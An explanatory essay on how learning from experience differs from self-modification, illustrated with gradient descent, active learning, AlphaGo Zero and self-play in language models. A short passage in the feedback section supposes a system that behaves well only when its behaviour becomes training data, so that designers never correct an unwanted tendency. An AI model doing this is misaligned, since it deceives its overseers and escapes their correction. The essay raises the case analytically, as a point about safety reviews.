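# The difference between learning from experience and self-modification

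## What changes when a system learns

A system learns from experience when the inputs it receives leave a lasting change in what it knows or can do. It modifies itself, in the strict sense, when it changes the way it learns. People often treat the two as the same, and some hold that every learner modifies itself because its own behaviour helps to determine what it becomes. The difference matters in artificial intelligence because the prediction of an intelligence explosion (rapid, accelerating growth in machine ability caused by machines improving machines) depends on systems that improve themselves. It is not obvious which of the two processes this self-improvement requires.

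A student who chooses a statistics course over Latin affects what she will know by the end of the term, but her choice doesn't change how she learns from a lecture. A program might learn to predict delivery times by adjusting a number after each old delivery record, then replace the rule it uses to make those adjustments. The program also affects its own future, but it does so by changing how it learns from any record, not by choosing different records.

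### The parts of a learner

To state the difference exactly, it helps to take a learner apart. Its inputs are the data or experiences that reach it. Its learned state is what those inputs change, such as a network's weights or a person's knowledge and skills. The learning mechanism turns inputs into changes of the learned state, and it includes both the update rule and the range of predictors that the rule can reach. Finally there is a criterion, the standard by which the learner or its designer selects and judges changes; in machine learning this is usually a reward or a loss function, a number that measures error. One step of learning is then

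s(t+1) = U(s(t), x(t))

where s(t) is the learned state at step t, x(t) is the input at that step and U is the learning mechanism. The criterion enters through U, which needs some measure of better and worse, but it deserves its own name because a system could keep its update rule and swap the standard.

In the formula, x can depend on s. A chess program that learns from its own games meets positions that depend on its present skill, and a student who knows some algebra can enrol in courses that are closed to one who does not. Such learners can have a great deal of influence over their inputs without changing U. Control over the learning mechanism is the power to change U, so that the same state and input would give a different result.

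Early learning programs could learn from experience without being able to change the assumptions and methods they learned with. *Models of Learning Systems* (1978), an article in the *Encyclopedia of Computer Science and Technology*, divides a learner into a performance element that does the task, an instance selector that supplies training examples, a critic that compares results with a standard, and a learning element that makes the changes. Selection can be passive, with an experimenter supplying every example, or active, as in Popplestone's tic-tac-toe program, which formed rival hypotheses about winning positions and then generated positions to choose between them. The article calls the fixed assumptions and methods within which the learner works its "world model". A single-layer learner cannot alter its world model, but its designer can, and so can a second learning system stacked on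 top.

Samuel's checkers program had such a second layer. The lower layer tuned the weights on a given set of board features. The upper layer assessed how well the lower one learned with those features and replaced useless ones with others from a list Samuel had drawn up, which changed what the lower layer could learn. In the version the article describes, both layers worked from a fixed list of expert moves, whereas Popplestone's program chose its own examples but, as far as the article's account goes, kept one way of learning from them.

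### One step of gradient descent

Suppose the delivery program predicts a trip's duration in minutes by multiplying its distance in kilometres by a single weight, w, currently 3. The true figure is 5 minutes per kilometre. The next record is of a 2 km trip that took 10 minutes. The program predicts 6, so the error is −4 and the loss, which is the error squared, is 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16, so raising w would lower the loss. Gradient descent, the standard family of update rules for neural networks, subtracts the slope times a step size. With a step size of 0.05, w moves from 3 to 3.8. For the same trip, the program would now predict 7.6 minutes, with a loss of 5.76. Only the weight has changed, and the program will process the next record with the same update rule, step size and loss function.

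If the program could have picked its record, a 1 km trip that took 5 minutes would have moved w only to 3.2, while a 3 km trip that took 15 minutes would have moved it to 4.8, which is nearly right. Choosing its input can therefore matter a good deal to what a program learns, and here the choice affects w only through x.

Replacing the rule U with Newton's method, by contrast, changes how the system learns from every later record. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature of the loss, which is 8 for the 2 km trip, instead of multiplying it by a fixed step size. From the same weight and the same record, it moves w by 2, to exactly 5. In this simple problem, it would reach 5 from any starting weight and with any accurate record.

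A program is also limited by the range of predictors it can represent. Suppose every delivery also takes 4 minutes of loading. A program that can only multiply distance by a weight cannot express that, however many records it uses and however well it chooses them, because it needs a second number to add on. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, make the same point with a learner that fits polynomials. Switching optimizers changes how the learner moves through a given set of functions, while raising the degree of the polynomial adds new functions to the set and keeps all the old ones. The paper notes that classical learning theory typically fixes both the update rule and the set of functions in advance and lets only the parameters adapt.

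Researchers who study self-improvement often write a second equation for the mechanism. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, has one equation in which an "improver" uses experience to produce a new learner, and another in which experience changes the improver itself. When the learning process is fixed, the improver stays the same from round to round. The improver covers more than the mechanism in the formula above, because it includes the procedures that select experience. By this definition, a robot that detects that it has too few examples of objects slipping from its grip, and changes its sampling to get more, has revised its improver.

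That choice is reasonable for someone who wants to know what makes robots better, since better sampling does speed up learning. But it leaves unclear whether the robot got more out of its data or just got better data. Han and colleagues address this in their discussion of measurement. To separate how well a system uses experience from how well it gathers it, they propose some comparisons in which the old and new improvers work from the same data and others in which each gathers its own.

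### Koch's four regimes

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, proposes a finer classification for comparing human and artificial cognition on the same terms. It distinguishes functional rules, which constrain what a system does; modification mechanisms, which can change those rules; and evaluation criteria, which are used to select or judge a change. In gradient descent, the weights are rules, the optimizer (the code that carries out the updates) is a mechanism, and the loss function is a criterion. Koch sorts episodes of change into four regimes according to the deepest part that changes.

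| Regime | Deepest part that changes | Human example | Machine example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | A withdrawal reflex, over a brief episode | An automaton with a fixed transition table |
| Local | A low-level rule, such as a weight | A learned association growing stronger | Gradient descent, if the optimizer is part of the system |
| Structural | A control rule or a modification mechanism | Switching to a new sorting rule in a card-sorting test | Architecture search, if the search controller is part of the system |
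| Evaluative | The criterion itself | A transformation of preferences, as a candidate | No uncontroversial case |

The classification depends on the timescale. A reflex that looks fixed over a few seconds can change with conditioning over weeks, which moves it into the local regime. Koch's psychological example of local change, the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, has the same structure as the delivery program. Its equation stays fixed while the strength of an association changes by a fraction of the gap between its current value and the maximum that the outcome will support.

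Koch's structural regime covers control rules as well as control over the learning mechanism. Someone who switches from sorting cards by colour to sorting them by shape has reconfigured a control rule, but may still learn from feedback in the same way. Koch suggests a transfer test to tell the levels apart. After a local change, the system should behave differently on what it has learned, while its way of learning stays roughly stable. If the learning procedure itself has changed, the system's whole learning profile should shift across several tasks. Koch reports no experiments, so the test is only a proposal for what to measure.

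The evaluative regime raises a difficulty because any definite choice between changes needs a standard that stays fixed while the choice is made. If the old criterion is used to justify its replacement, the revision is valid only by the old standard. If another criterion is used, one has to say what it is and where it came from. Designers who adjust a model's reward function do not put the model in this regime, because they change the criterion from outside. Koch treats the regime as a research hypothesis for both humans and machines.

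How deep a change goes is separate from whether the system represents what it is doing. Koch calls a modification blind when it happens without such a representation, and reflexive when the system's representation of the target or the mechanism plays a causal role in the change. A representation can also be idle. For example, having a complete map of their own neural connections would not enable a person to alter a single synapse. The student's choice of a course is reflexive because she knows what she lacks and acts on that knowledge, but she sets out to change only her learned state. People are probably tempted to call her choice self-modification largely because it is deliberate, but being deliberate does not make the change deeper.

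Blind changes can also alter more than the weights. *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (Baydin, Martínez Rubio and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to change the step size of gradient descent during training. The basic rule multiplies the two most recent slopes, scales the product by a small constant and adds the result to the step size. The step size grows when the slopes have the same sign and shrinks when their signs differ, since differing signs suggest that the last step overshot. In the delivery example, the first two slopes are −16 and −9.6, with a product of 153.6. With a constant of 0.0001, the step size rises from 0.05 to about 0.065, and the second update takes w to about 4.43 instead of 4.28. The program has changed part of its update rule without any representation of itself as a learner.

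In *Gradient Descent*, Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) stacked optimizers, with one adjusting the step size, another adjusting the constant that governs those adjustments, and so on. However many levels there are, a human still sets the constant at the top. In one of their tests, plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 reached 77.48% accuracy, and adding a second optimizer to tune the step size raised this to 88.35%. When they started again with the step size fixed at 0.145, the value that the tuning had arrived at, accuracy was 88.81%, so an ordinary learner with a better constant could achieve all of the gain in that test.

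Whether a changing step size counts as a change to the learning mechanism depends on how U is defined. Under a strict reading of Koch's definitions it does, since the step size belongs to the update rule. Han and colleagues would probably disagree, because they consider a system that accumulates optimizer statistics under an unchanged procedure to be only running that procedure. One can always include the step size in the learned state and treat the two formulas together as a larger, fixed U. Both descriptions give the same numbers. Anyone claiming that a system has changed its learning mechanism therefore has to specify the original mechanism. Relative to plain gradient descent, the step size does change, though it is a single number updated by a fixed formula.

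### Where the system ends

The machine examples in the table depend on what counts as "part of the system". Koch reserves the term self-modification for changes that a system's own functioning produces. If an outside trainer runs gradient descent on a model, the model is not modifying itself. If the system includes both the model and its optimizer, the same event may count as self-modification of the local kind. If it includes a whole automated pipeline that also searches for architectures, structural self-modification becomes a defensible description. Widening the boundary changes which object is being described but gives the model no new power, so Koch asks anyone who attributes self-modification to a system to state the boundary and keep it the same across examples.

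In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the boundary between agent and environment is conventionally based on control. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, places outside the agent anything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore outside the agent. The computation of reward is also outside, even when it happens inside the robot's body, because it defines the task. Different purposes may still call for different boundaries. Applied strictly, the convention would also place a fixed update rule outside the agent, and if the agent gained the power to rewrite that rule, the rule would become part of the agent.

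The same procedure can count as learning or as self-modification, depending on who controls it. Neural networks that train for a long time can lose their ability to learn from new data, and engineers counter this by resetting some of the units. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) treat such resets as ordinary continual learning when someone outside the system specifies them, and as self-modification when the agent can alter the resetting procedure, bypass it or select it strategically. Similarly, if an engineer had installed Newton's method in the delivery program overnight, the program would have the same rule the next morning, and make the same predictions from then on, as if it had installed the method itself. Inspecting the finished code would not reveal who made the change. Classifying it requires knowing its history and deciding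 whether the engineer counts as part of the system.

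## Arguments that every learner modifies itself

The definitions above reserve "self-modification" for a learner that replaces its update rule, which may seem pedantic. A learner that acts, takes in the results and comes out different has changed itself in the ordinary sense of the words. People defend this broader usage by pointing out that the change lasts, that it alters the program behind the behaviour, or that the learner's own choice brought it about.

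### A change that lasts

The argument from persistence holds that a learner modifies itself because its own activity changes it and the change lasts. A chess program that plays a thousand games against itself and trains on them will play differently afterwards, whereas a pocket calculator is unchanged by adding two numbers. "Self-modification" therefore seems a fair name for what happens to the chess program. Defenders of this argument also don't need to say exactly what the learning mechanism is.

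But a footpath across a field fits the same description if the system includes the people who walk on it. They trample the grass, the grass dies, and the bare strip attracts more walkers. The system acts and is lastingly different afterwards, and the difference affects what it does next. A defender of the argument could exclude this case by counting only the path as the system, since the path does not act. But defining the system that narrowly would also exclude a network trained by an outside optimizer.

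A thermostat that keeps a log raises a different problem. Suppose it turns the heating on below 19 degrees and records the temperature once a minute. After a day it holds 1,440 new entries, but it still responds to a cold room exactly as it did before. If keeping this log counts as self-modification, so does saving anything to a memory card. The obvious fix is to require that the lasting change affect later behaviour. Now suppose the thermostat uses its log to calculate the average time the room took to warm up on the last ten mornings, and starts the heating that long before seven o'clock. With an average of 40 minutes it starts at 6:20, and after a cold spell raises the average to 55 it starts at 6:05. The thermostat now learns, so it meets the new requirement, but it applies the same averaging formula every day. The new requirement also still counts the footpath as modifying itself.

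Koch gives a general reason why a lasting change need not be self-modification. In an ordinary dynamical system, a fixed law produces each state from the previous one, so the state can keep changing forever while the law stays the same. How long a change lasts therefore does not determine whether it is a change to the state or to the law. For example, the thermostat's log may survive for years, while a program could replace its update rule and restore the old one a second later.

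If every lasting change a system makes to itself counted as self-modification, the term would exclude little beyond systems that act without lasting effects on themselves, such as calculators. People can use the term that way, but they will then need another one for what the delivery program does when it installs Newton's method.

### Weights as the program

In conventional software, the code determines the behaviour, so editing the code changes the program. In a neural network, the code is mostly a generic routine of multiplications and additions. Two networks with identical code can do different things, such as translating French and playing chess, because their weights differ. For a user's purposes, the weights are therefore most of the program, and training rewrites them. Synapses, the connections between nerve cells, play a similar role in the brain. On this argument, a learner whose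 behaviour leads to new weights has rewritten its own program, and the distinction between learned state and learning mechanism is carried over from older software.

A version of this argument appeared in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, in a discussion of recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement a system makes to itself helps it make the next. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term. Yudkowsky had argued that inventing science did not rewrite anybody's neural circuitry, so human history was a poor guide to a machine that could rewrite its own. A commenter named Pearson objected that human circuitry does change. People grow new cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, throughout their lives, and people who are born blind and read braille devote more of their brains to their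 fingers. Pearson added that, in some sense, all knowledge is wiring in the brain.

Yudkowsky answered that by "constant brains" he meant brains with constant adaptation algorithms, such as an algorithm for rewiring through reinforcement, not brains with constant synaptic networks.

The answer works because "program" can mean either what turns a question into an answer, which depends mostly on the weights, or the learning mechanism. When the delivery program's weight rose from 3 to 3.8, its predictions changed for every trip, but its update rule stayed the same. The 2 km record that had moved the weight by 0.8 would now move it by only 0.48, because the rule's result depends on the current weight. If someone set the weight back to 3 and supplied the record again, the weight would return to 3.8. Switching to Newton's method would change the rule itself, and the same reset and record would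 then give 5.

Of Pearson's two examples, the larger finger area is easier to explain, because a fixed rule could produce it from years of reading by touch. But if new cells enlarge the range of things a brain can learn, as a second adjustable number would for the delivery program, they alter the learning mechanism as defined here, even though nobody decides to grow them. The exchange did not settle whether they enlarge that range. Pearson replied that we do not know how deep the brain's adaptation goes, and that it was premature to assume a constant algorithm. Evolution's methods of adaptation themselves vary, including the forms of genetic transfer and the rates of reproduction.

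That is a fair challenge to Yudkowsky's factual claim about brains. It also accepts the distinction between learning and self-modification, since asking whether the adaptation algorithm is constant only makes sense if a brain could learn a great deal without changing that algorithm.

A harder objection is that the line between state and mechanism depends on the description, as it did with the adjustable step size. A computer's processor follows the same instruction set whatever it runs, so at that level even a program that installs Newton's method only changes the contents of memory. Nothing would count as self-modifying if fixed underlying rules were enough to rule it out, and everything with a memory would count if a change in memory were enough. The economist Robin Hanson made the related point in the 2008 discussion that one can describe a new thing as unprecedented or as another example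 of something familiar, depending on which abstractions one emphasises, so the issue is which abstractions make the most sense. Yudkowsky thought it a weak response to choose an abstraction too coarse to represent the disputed feedback loop and then extrapolate from trends in which the loop was absent.

That argument depends on how much difference the loop makes, so neither of them could win it by definition. But if the aim is only to predict what a learner will do with new data, some descriptions are plainly better. Someone who knows the delivery program's current weight and update rule can calculate the effect of any record, which they couldn't do if they knew only that "the program changed."

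### The learner as author

A better argument for the broad view is that a learner modifies itself when its own choice causes the change. This excludes footpaths, rivers and thermostats, which don't choose anything, and it fits the way people speak of making something of themselves through study. It also fits our judgements of responsibility, since we may blame a doctor for failing to keep up with medicine even though nobody blames her for how human memory works.

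But a choice can cause a change in different ways. A child who touches a hot stove makes herself wary of stoves from then on, but she did not touch it for that purpose. An adult who is afraid of dogs and arranges to spend an hour a week with a placid one chooses the experience for its effect on her, though she still does not determine how much each visit reduces her fear. She would need something like a drug that made each visit reduce it more, and by taking one she would change how she learns.

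Choosing experiences for their effect can go a long way, as the delivery program shows. With its step size of 0.05, an accurate record of a trip of d kilometres multiplies the gap between the weight and its true value of 5 by

1 − 0.1d²

A program with this information could request a trip of about 3.16 km, the square root of 10, which would close the gap completely from any starting weight. Newton's method also gets there in one step. If we looked only at the resulting weight, we would have to call both programs equally responsible for it.

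The two programs differ when they learn from a record they did not choose. If the next delivery is 1 km away, the program that relies on choosing its trips closes a tenth of the gap, while the one with Newton's method closes all of it.

The same ambiguity arose elsewhere in the 2008 discussion, when the commenter Tim Tyler argued that brains had been shaping brains for millions of years, because animals choose their mates with their brains and the results appear in the next generation. Yudkowsky replied with a caricature in which a cavewoman falls in love with a man because she foresees that his slightly mutated visual cortex, useless in itself, will make further useful mutations possible. Real mate choice involves no such foresight. It increases selection pressure on certain traits, but the blind parts of evolution remain blind. Tyler had identified a real feedback loop, since the choosing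 brain does affect later brains. But the animal does not choose its mate to improve brain design, and it does not determine how variation and inheritance work. Its choice also changes the brains of its descendants rather than its own.

### Active learning as recursive self-improvement

Buckman (2022), in the blog post *Recursively self-improving AI is already here*, equates recursive self-improvement with active learning, an established family of methods where a learner selects the examples it will train on. The post starts from a generic picture of self-improvement in which code becomes a working program, the program receives a score, and it uses the score to write new code. A machine-learning program, however, consists of code and data. The learning algorithm acts like a compiler, the tool that turns written code into something a computer can run, and its output depends on both. Better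 data improve the result just as better code does, so the system can improve itself by adding to its dataset and never needs to change its code.

Buckman's example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Instead of the user prompting GPT-3, GPT-3 prompts the user with an unfinished sum about eight apples, half of which somebody has eaten. The user types "four". OpenAI stores that answer with thousands of others and trains the model on the enlarged dataset overnight. By the next day, GPT-3 can do arithmetic with apples.

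The loop is real, since the network trained on today's answers will write tomorrow's questions and may well write better ones. But GPT-3 supplies only the question. The user supplies the answer, and a training procedure that OpenAI designed determines how the answer changes the weights. In the generic picture that Buckman starts from, the program writes code, and new code could contain a new way of learning. In the apples example, the system adds a row to a dataset, and the next morning's network has the same architecture and will learn by the same procedure. Both loops can improve performance, but the one in the apples example allows a narrower range of changes, unless the data can themselves teach the network a new way to learn.

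Buckman concludes from the comparison that recursive self-improvement alone is nothing to fear and that sudden takeoffs deserve scepticism. Researchers have worked on active learning for years without producing a superintelligence, and Buckman gives two reasons: the algorithms are poor, and feedback usually has to come from the physical world. Somebody has to label an example, a robot has to move, or an artist has to draw a picture, and faster computers do not speed any of this up.

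The track record comes from systems that choose data under a fixed learning procedure, so it provides little evidence about systems that can replace the procedure. The point about feedback carries over better, since a program with a new update rule still needs data to learn from and some way to check whether the rule works. But the delay depends on how many pieces of feedback the learner needs as well as how long each one takes. If the delivery program starts at 3 and sees only 2 km trips, gradient descent needs 11 records to bring the weight within 0.01 of the true value, and Newton's method needs one. If each record took a day to arrive, gradient descent would take 11 days and Newton's method would take one. Buckman accepts that active learning could become much more efficient, but argues that any learner must see some minimum amount of data to reach a correct conclusion. That seems right,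 but nobody knows how far today's learning mechanisms are above the minimum, and experience with active learning under those same mechanisms is not a good way to find out.

### Feedback that needs no self-modification

Defenders of the broad usage are right that a learner's behaviour can shape its learned state in ways that matter, even when its learning mechanism never changes. Suppose every order the delivery company receives is for a 4 km trip, which takes 20 minutes, and the company accepts an order only if the program predicts less than 30. A program that starts with a weight of 3 predicts 12 minutes, so the company accepts the orders, and after a few trips the resulting records bring the weight close to 5. A program that starts at 8 predicts 32 minutes, so the company turns down every order, no records arrive, and the weight stays at 8. Both programs have the same update rule, but the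 second one's error prevents the company from collecting the data that would correct it.

The same thing can happen where more is at stake. A fraud filter that blocks an honest customer's payment may never receive evidence that the payment was genuine. A system that understood its own training could even influence what it learns deliberately, by behaving well whenever its behaviour would become training data, so that its designers never trained away a tendency they would have disliked. It could do this without access to the training code, so a safety review that looked only for changes to the update rule would miss it.

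The two powers call for different precautions, which the broad usage obscures. The delivery company can fix its problem by accepting a few orders at random, so that it gets some records regardless of what the program predicts. That would be little protection against a program with permission to replace its own update rule or loss function, because such a program could learn from perfectly representative records and still change in ways nobody intended. To guard against that, the company would have to restrict who and what can write to the training code, and check that the code has not changed. An engineer who reports that a system "cannot modify itself" may mean that the training code is locked, which is useful to know but is also true of the program stuck at 8. If the engineer means that the system's behaviour has no effect on what it later learns, the report will be false of almost any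 system that trains on the results of its own use.

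## What a learner gains by choosing its own inputs

A learner that cannot modify its training code can still gain a great deal by choosing its examples. In the textbook case, it learns as much from ten well-chosen examples as from a thousand random ones.

### Searching for a cut-off

Suppose every point on a line from 0 to 1 has a label, "yes" above an unknown cut-off and "no" below it. The learner must locate the cut-off to within 0.001, and each label costs money. Its learning mechanism is to remember the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" it has seen, and to use the lowest "yes" as its estimate.

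If the points arrive at random, the estimate becomes accurate enough only when one of them lands in the strip of width 0.001 just above the cut-off. Each point has a one in 1,000 chance of landing there, so the learner needs 1,000 labels on average. But after 1,000 labels there is still a 37% chance that no point has landed in the strip, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 labels.

If the learner picks the points, it can always ask about the middle of the interval that remains. Say the cut-off is 0.3. The label at 0.5 is "yes", so the cut-off must be lower. The label at 0.25 is "no", so the cut-off must be higher, and the next question is about 0.375. Each answer halves the interval, so after ten answers it is 1/1,024 wide, just under 0.001.

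According to Zhu's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023), reaching an acceptable error of ε requires at least on the order of 1/ε labels with random examples, but on the order of log(1/ε) with halving. Reducing the acceptable error from a thousandth to a millionth therefore multiplies the number of random labels by 1,000 but adds only about ten chosen ones. *Activized Learning* (2011) puts the equivalent of m random labels at log₂(m) + 1 chosen ones, which is about 11 when m is 1,000.

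The saving depends on basing each question on the earlier answers. A learner that had to choose all ten points in advance could do no better than space them evenly, which would leave an interval about 0.09 wide.

Zhu cautions that savings on this scale typically appear only with simple sets of predictors and fairly reliable labels. A single wrong answer at 0.5 permanently sends the search into the wrong half of the line. If one label in ten is wrong at random, the chance of getting ten correct answers is 35%. Asking every question five times and taking the majority answer raises it to about 92%, but requires 50 labels. Labels are also often least reliable close to the cut-off, where the halving learner asks most of its questions, and the number of repetitions needed grows without limit as the error rate approaches 50%. Zhu cites a classical result that choosing examples brings no improvement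 when the noise is high enough.

Zhu gets around that result by letting the learner answer "don't know" for a penalty slightly smaller than that of a random guess. This restores the exponential saving without assuming low noise. However, it adds a new kind of prediction and a new way of scoring it, so the designer has changed the learning mechanism and the criterion as well as the questions.

### An error floor

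A learner that cannot represent the right rule will still make errors however well it chooses its inputs, as with the delivery program that had no way to add loading time. In the cut-off problem, suppose the true rule is "yes between 0.3 and 0.6", but the learner can represent only rules of the form "yes above a cut-off". If new points are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a cut-off at 0.3 gets everything above 0.6 wrong, for an error of 0.4. A cut-off at 0.6 also misses every true "yes", for an error of 0.7. The best cut-off is 1, which answers "no" everywhere and is wrong only between 0.3 and 0.6, so the error cannot fall below 0.3 whichever points the learner chooses and however many labels it gets.

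Halving does worse than that floor. The learner asks about 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and so on, gets the same answers as before, and settles near 0.3 with an error of 0.4. It never asks about a point above 0.5, so none of the answers contradict a single cut-off. A learner that took 1,000 random labels and picked the cut-off with the fewest mistakes would get many "no" labels above 0.6 and end up close to "always no", with a lower error than the learner that chose its own questions.

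In learning theory, a learner's total error is the error of the best rule it can represent, here 0.3, plus any error beyond that. Better inputs can reduce only the second part.

To remove the floor, the learner needs a wider set of predictors, such as all rules of the form "yes between a and b". Choosing inputs then works well again. The first question, at 0.5, gets a "yes", and nine halvings on each side find the two edges to within 0.001, for 19 labels in all. But if the "yes" interval were only 0.01 wide, the learner would need about 100 random tries on average to hit it before it could start halving. The procedure in *Activized Learning* samples some labels first, and if all of them are "no", it answers "no" everywhere.

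### Self-play

A reinforcement learner's actions affect which situations and rewards it trains on. In self-play, the learner plays against itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it improves.

The historical case is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the company DeepMind, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It started in 2017 from random weights and used no human games. A neural network takes a board position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, p, and a forecast of the winner, v. Before every move, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations that use the network to suggest moves and judge positions. The search produces its own move probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than p does. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1. Gradient descent then adjusts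 the weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the forecast was right, the second is small when the network's suggestions match the search's, and the third penalizes large weights. The improved network then guides the search in the next round of games.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee in a match by 100 games to 0.

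AlphaGo Zero's designers fixed nearly everything except the weights, including the rules of Go, the scoring of finished games, the network design, the tree search, the loss function and the use of gradient descent. The search alone accounts for a large part of the playing strength. After a second, longer training run, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins 75% of the time.

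Two comparisons by Silver and colleagues nearly separate the effect of the data from that of the mechanism. In one, they trained a network of the same design as the self-play program's on games by human experts. It was better at predicting human moves, but the self-play program was beating it within the first day of training. In the other, they trained four network designs on the same stored set of self-play games. Replacing the older type of network with a newer one, a residual network, improved play by more than 600 Elo points, and merging the move and forecast networks into one added about another 600. So much of the program's strength came from the games it generated, and much also came from engineers changing what it could learn from a given set of games.

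In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), acknowledged that the fast gains in Go happened without anything he would "remotely consider" a seed AI, his term for a system that starts improving its own design. Similarly, in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) class Samuel's checkers program and other early learners as "advanced learning systems" rather than self-improving ones, because their architectures and learning algorithms stayed fixed. That description arguably fits AlphaGo Zero better than it fits Samuel's program, because the upper layer of Samuel's program replaced the features its lower layer used for learning.

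### The replay check

If a learner's mechanism is fixed, choosing its own inputs adds nothing beyond the inputs themselves. If everything that reaches its update rule U is recorded and fed, in the same order, to an identical learner that chose none of it, the second learner must end up in the same state as the first. Both start in state s(0). U turns s(0) and the first input, x(0), into the same s(1) for both, then turns s(1) and x(1) into the same s(2), and so on to the end of the record.

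If a copy of AlphaGo Zero's initial random network were trained on the same positions, search probabilities and winners, in the same batches, it would end up with the same weights, apart from tiny rounding differences, without having played a game. Likewise, a second learner given the halving learner's ten labelled points would reach the same estimate of the cut-off.

The result is different when a learner has changed its mechanism along the way. If the delivery program starts at 3 and installs Newton's method between two 2 km records, it ends at 5. A copy that receives the same records but keeps gradient descent ends at 4.28, so the inputs alone do not explain the first program's result. This comparison works only if the copy starts with the original mechanism and the record leaves out the instruction that changed it. Inputs that themselves install a new way of learning must be treated separately.

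Two agents can train on identical data without learning equally well, as an experiment at DeepMind demonstrates. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) paired an active agent that played Atari games with a passive one that trained on exactly the same batches in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn to play well. Even when both networks received the same sequence of training targets, the passive one failed in all but the easiest games.

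The two networks started from different random weights, so this result doesn't refute the replay check. The networks tended to agree about the moves that the active agent made often and disagree about the ones it rarely tried. If the passive agent overrated a bad move, the data contained few examples that could correct it, since the active agent had no reason to keep making that move. An agent that plays for itself tries the moves it overrates, and the results correct its estimates. When half of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap disappeared, and even 10% to 20% reduced it substantially.

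Ostrovski and colleagues also ran a version in which the passive agent started with a copy of the active agent's trained weights. The active agent then kept playing but stopped learning, while the passive agent trained on the active agent's games. The passive agent's play rapidly got worse in all but the easiest games. Again, the two were not identical learners receiving the same updates, because only the passive agent was still learning.

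So the replay check does not imply that one learner's data will suit another. The ten points that locate a cut-off at 0.3 are nearly useless for a cut-off at 0.8, where the same questions would leave anything from 0.5 to 1 possible. Choosing is valuable because it gets a learner the inputs that its own current errors call for. Once those inputs are on record, it does not matter to a fixed mechanism who chose them. (Researchers who try the check on people have to manage without identical learners.)

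### When self-generated data keep helping

AlphaGo Zero's feedback was always correct because the rules of Go determine who won. Language models that generate their own training data usually have less reliable feedback, and the results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model writes small programming puzzles and then tries to solve them, while a program that runs code checks the answers. The model gets no reward for writing a puzzle that it always or never solves. Otherwise, the reward is one minus its success rate, so it is highest for puzzles the model rarely solves. Training only on these code puzzles raised the average mathematics test scores of two models with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) by 10.9 and 15.2 points. The designers fixed the types of puzzle, the rewards for writing and solving them, and the rule for updating the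 model.

Such gains could mean that the model has learned something new or that it does more reliably what it could already do occasionally. To test this, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, gave the trained and untrained versions of the same models many attempts at each problem. The self-play versions did better when given few attempts, but the untrained models caught up over many attempts and seemed to do slightly better, though that last difference was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play of this kind keeps a model within its original limits, because it can only reinforce solutions that the model sometimes produces.

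A model's current abilities limit the solutions it finds on a given day, but solving easier problems may make harder ones reachable. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence for this. It used 3,323 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For each unsolved problem, one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model wrote a related, simpler problem, and another copy tried to prove both. A third copy, the guide, scored the new problems for relevance and clarity. After 200 rounds, the small model had solved more of the original problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. The guided system also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the starting model does set a limit in principle,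 but within the paper's compute budgets, self-play went well beyond what repeated sampling from the untrained model could reach.

Their other runs show what kept the process going. When the problem-writer was not shown the unsolved problems and was rewarded only for difficulty, it wrote plenty of hard problems, but the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. When it was shown them but had no guide, its problems became long and contrived, and more than 80% ended up with conclusions of the form "this or that". The projected final solve rate was only modestly lower, at 65.5% instead of 67.1%. When the researchers froze the problem-writer, the solver mastered the kinds of problem the problem-writer could produce and ran out of useful ones.

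Theory also suggests that growth can continue for a long time under favourable conditions. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) models mathematics as a network of neighbouring theorems. If the network is well connected and training gives the prover certain guarantees, the number of proved theorems grows exponentially even when the problem-writer moves at random from theorem to theorem. Real mathematics and real provers may not satisfy those assumptions.

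Without an outside check on the answers, the gains seem to run out sooner. In R-Zero, one model writes questions, another answers each one several times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran this system for 15 rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems peaked in round 4 and was falling from round 9. To measure how much new material each round added, they trained a small model on the previous round's text and tested how much worse it was at predicting the new text. This difference reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked, which suggests that the system was by then training mostly on familiar material. However, the measure detects only whether text is unfamiliar, so unfamiliar nonsense would also score well.

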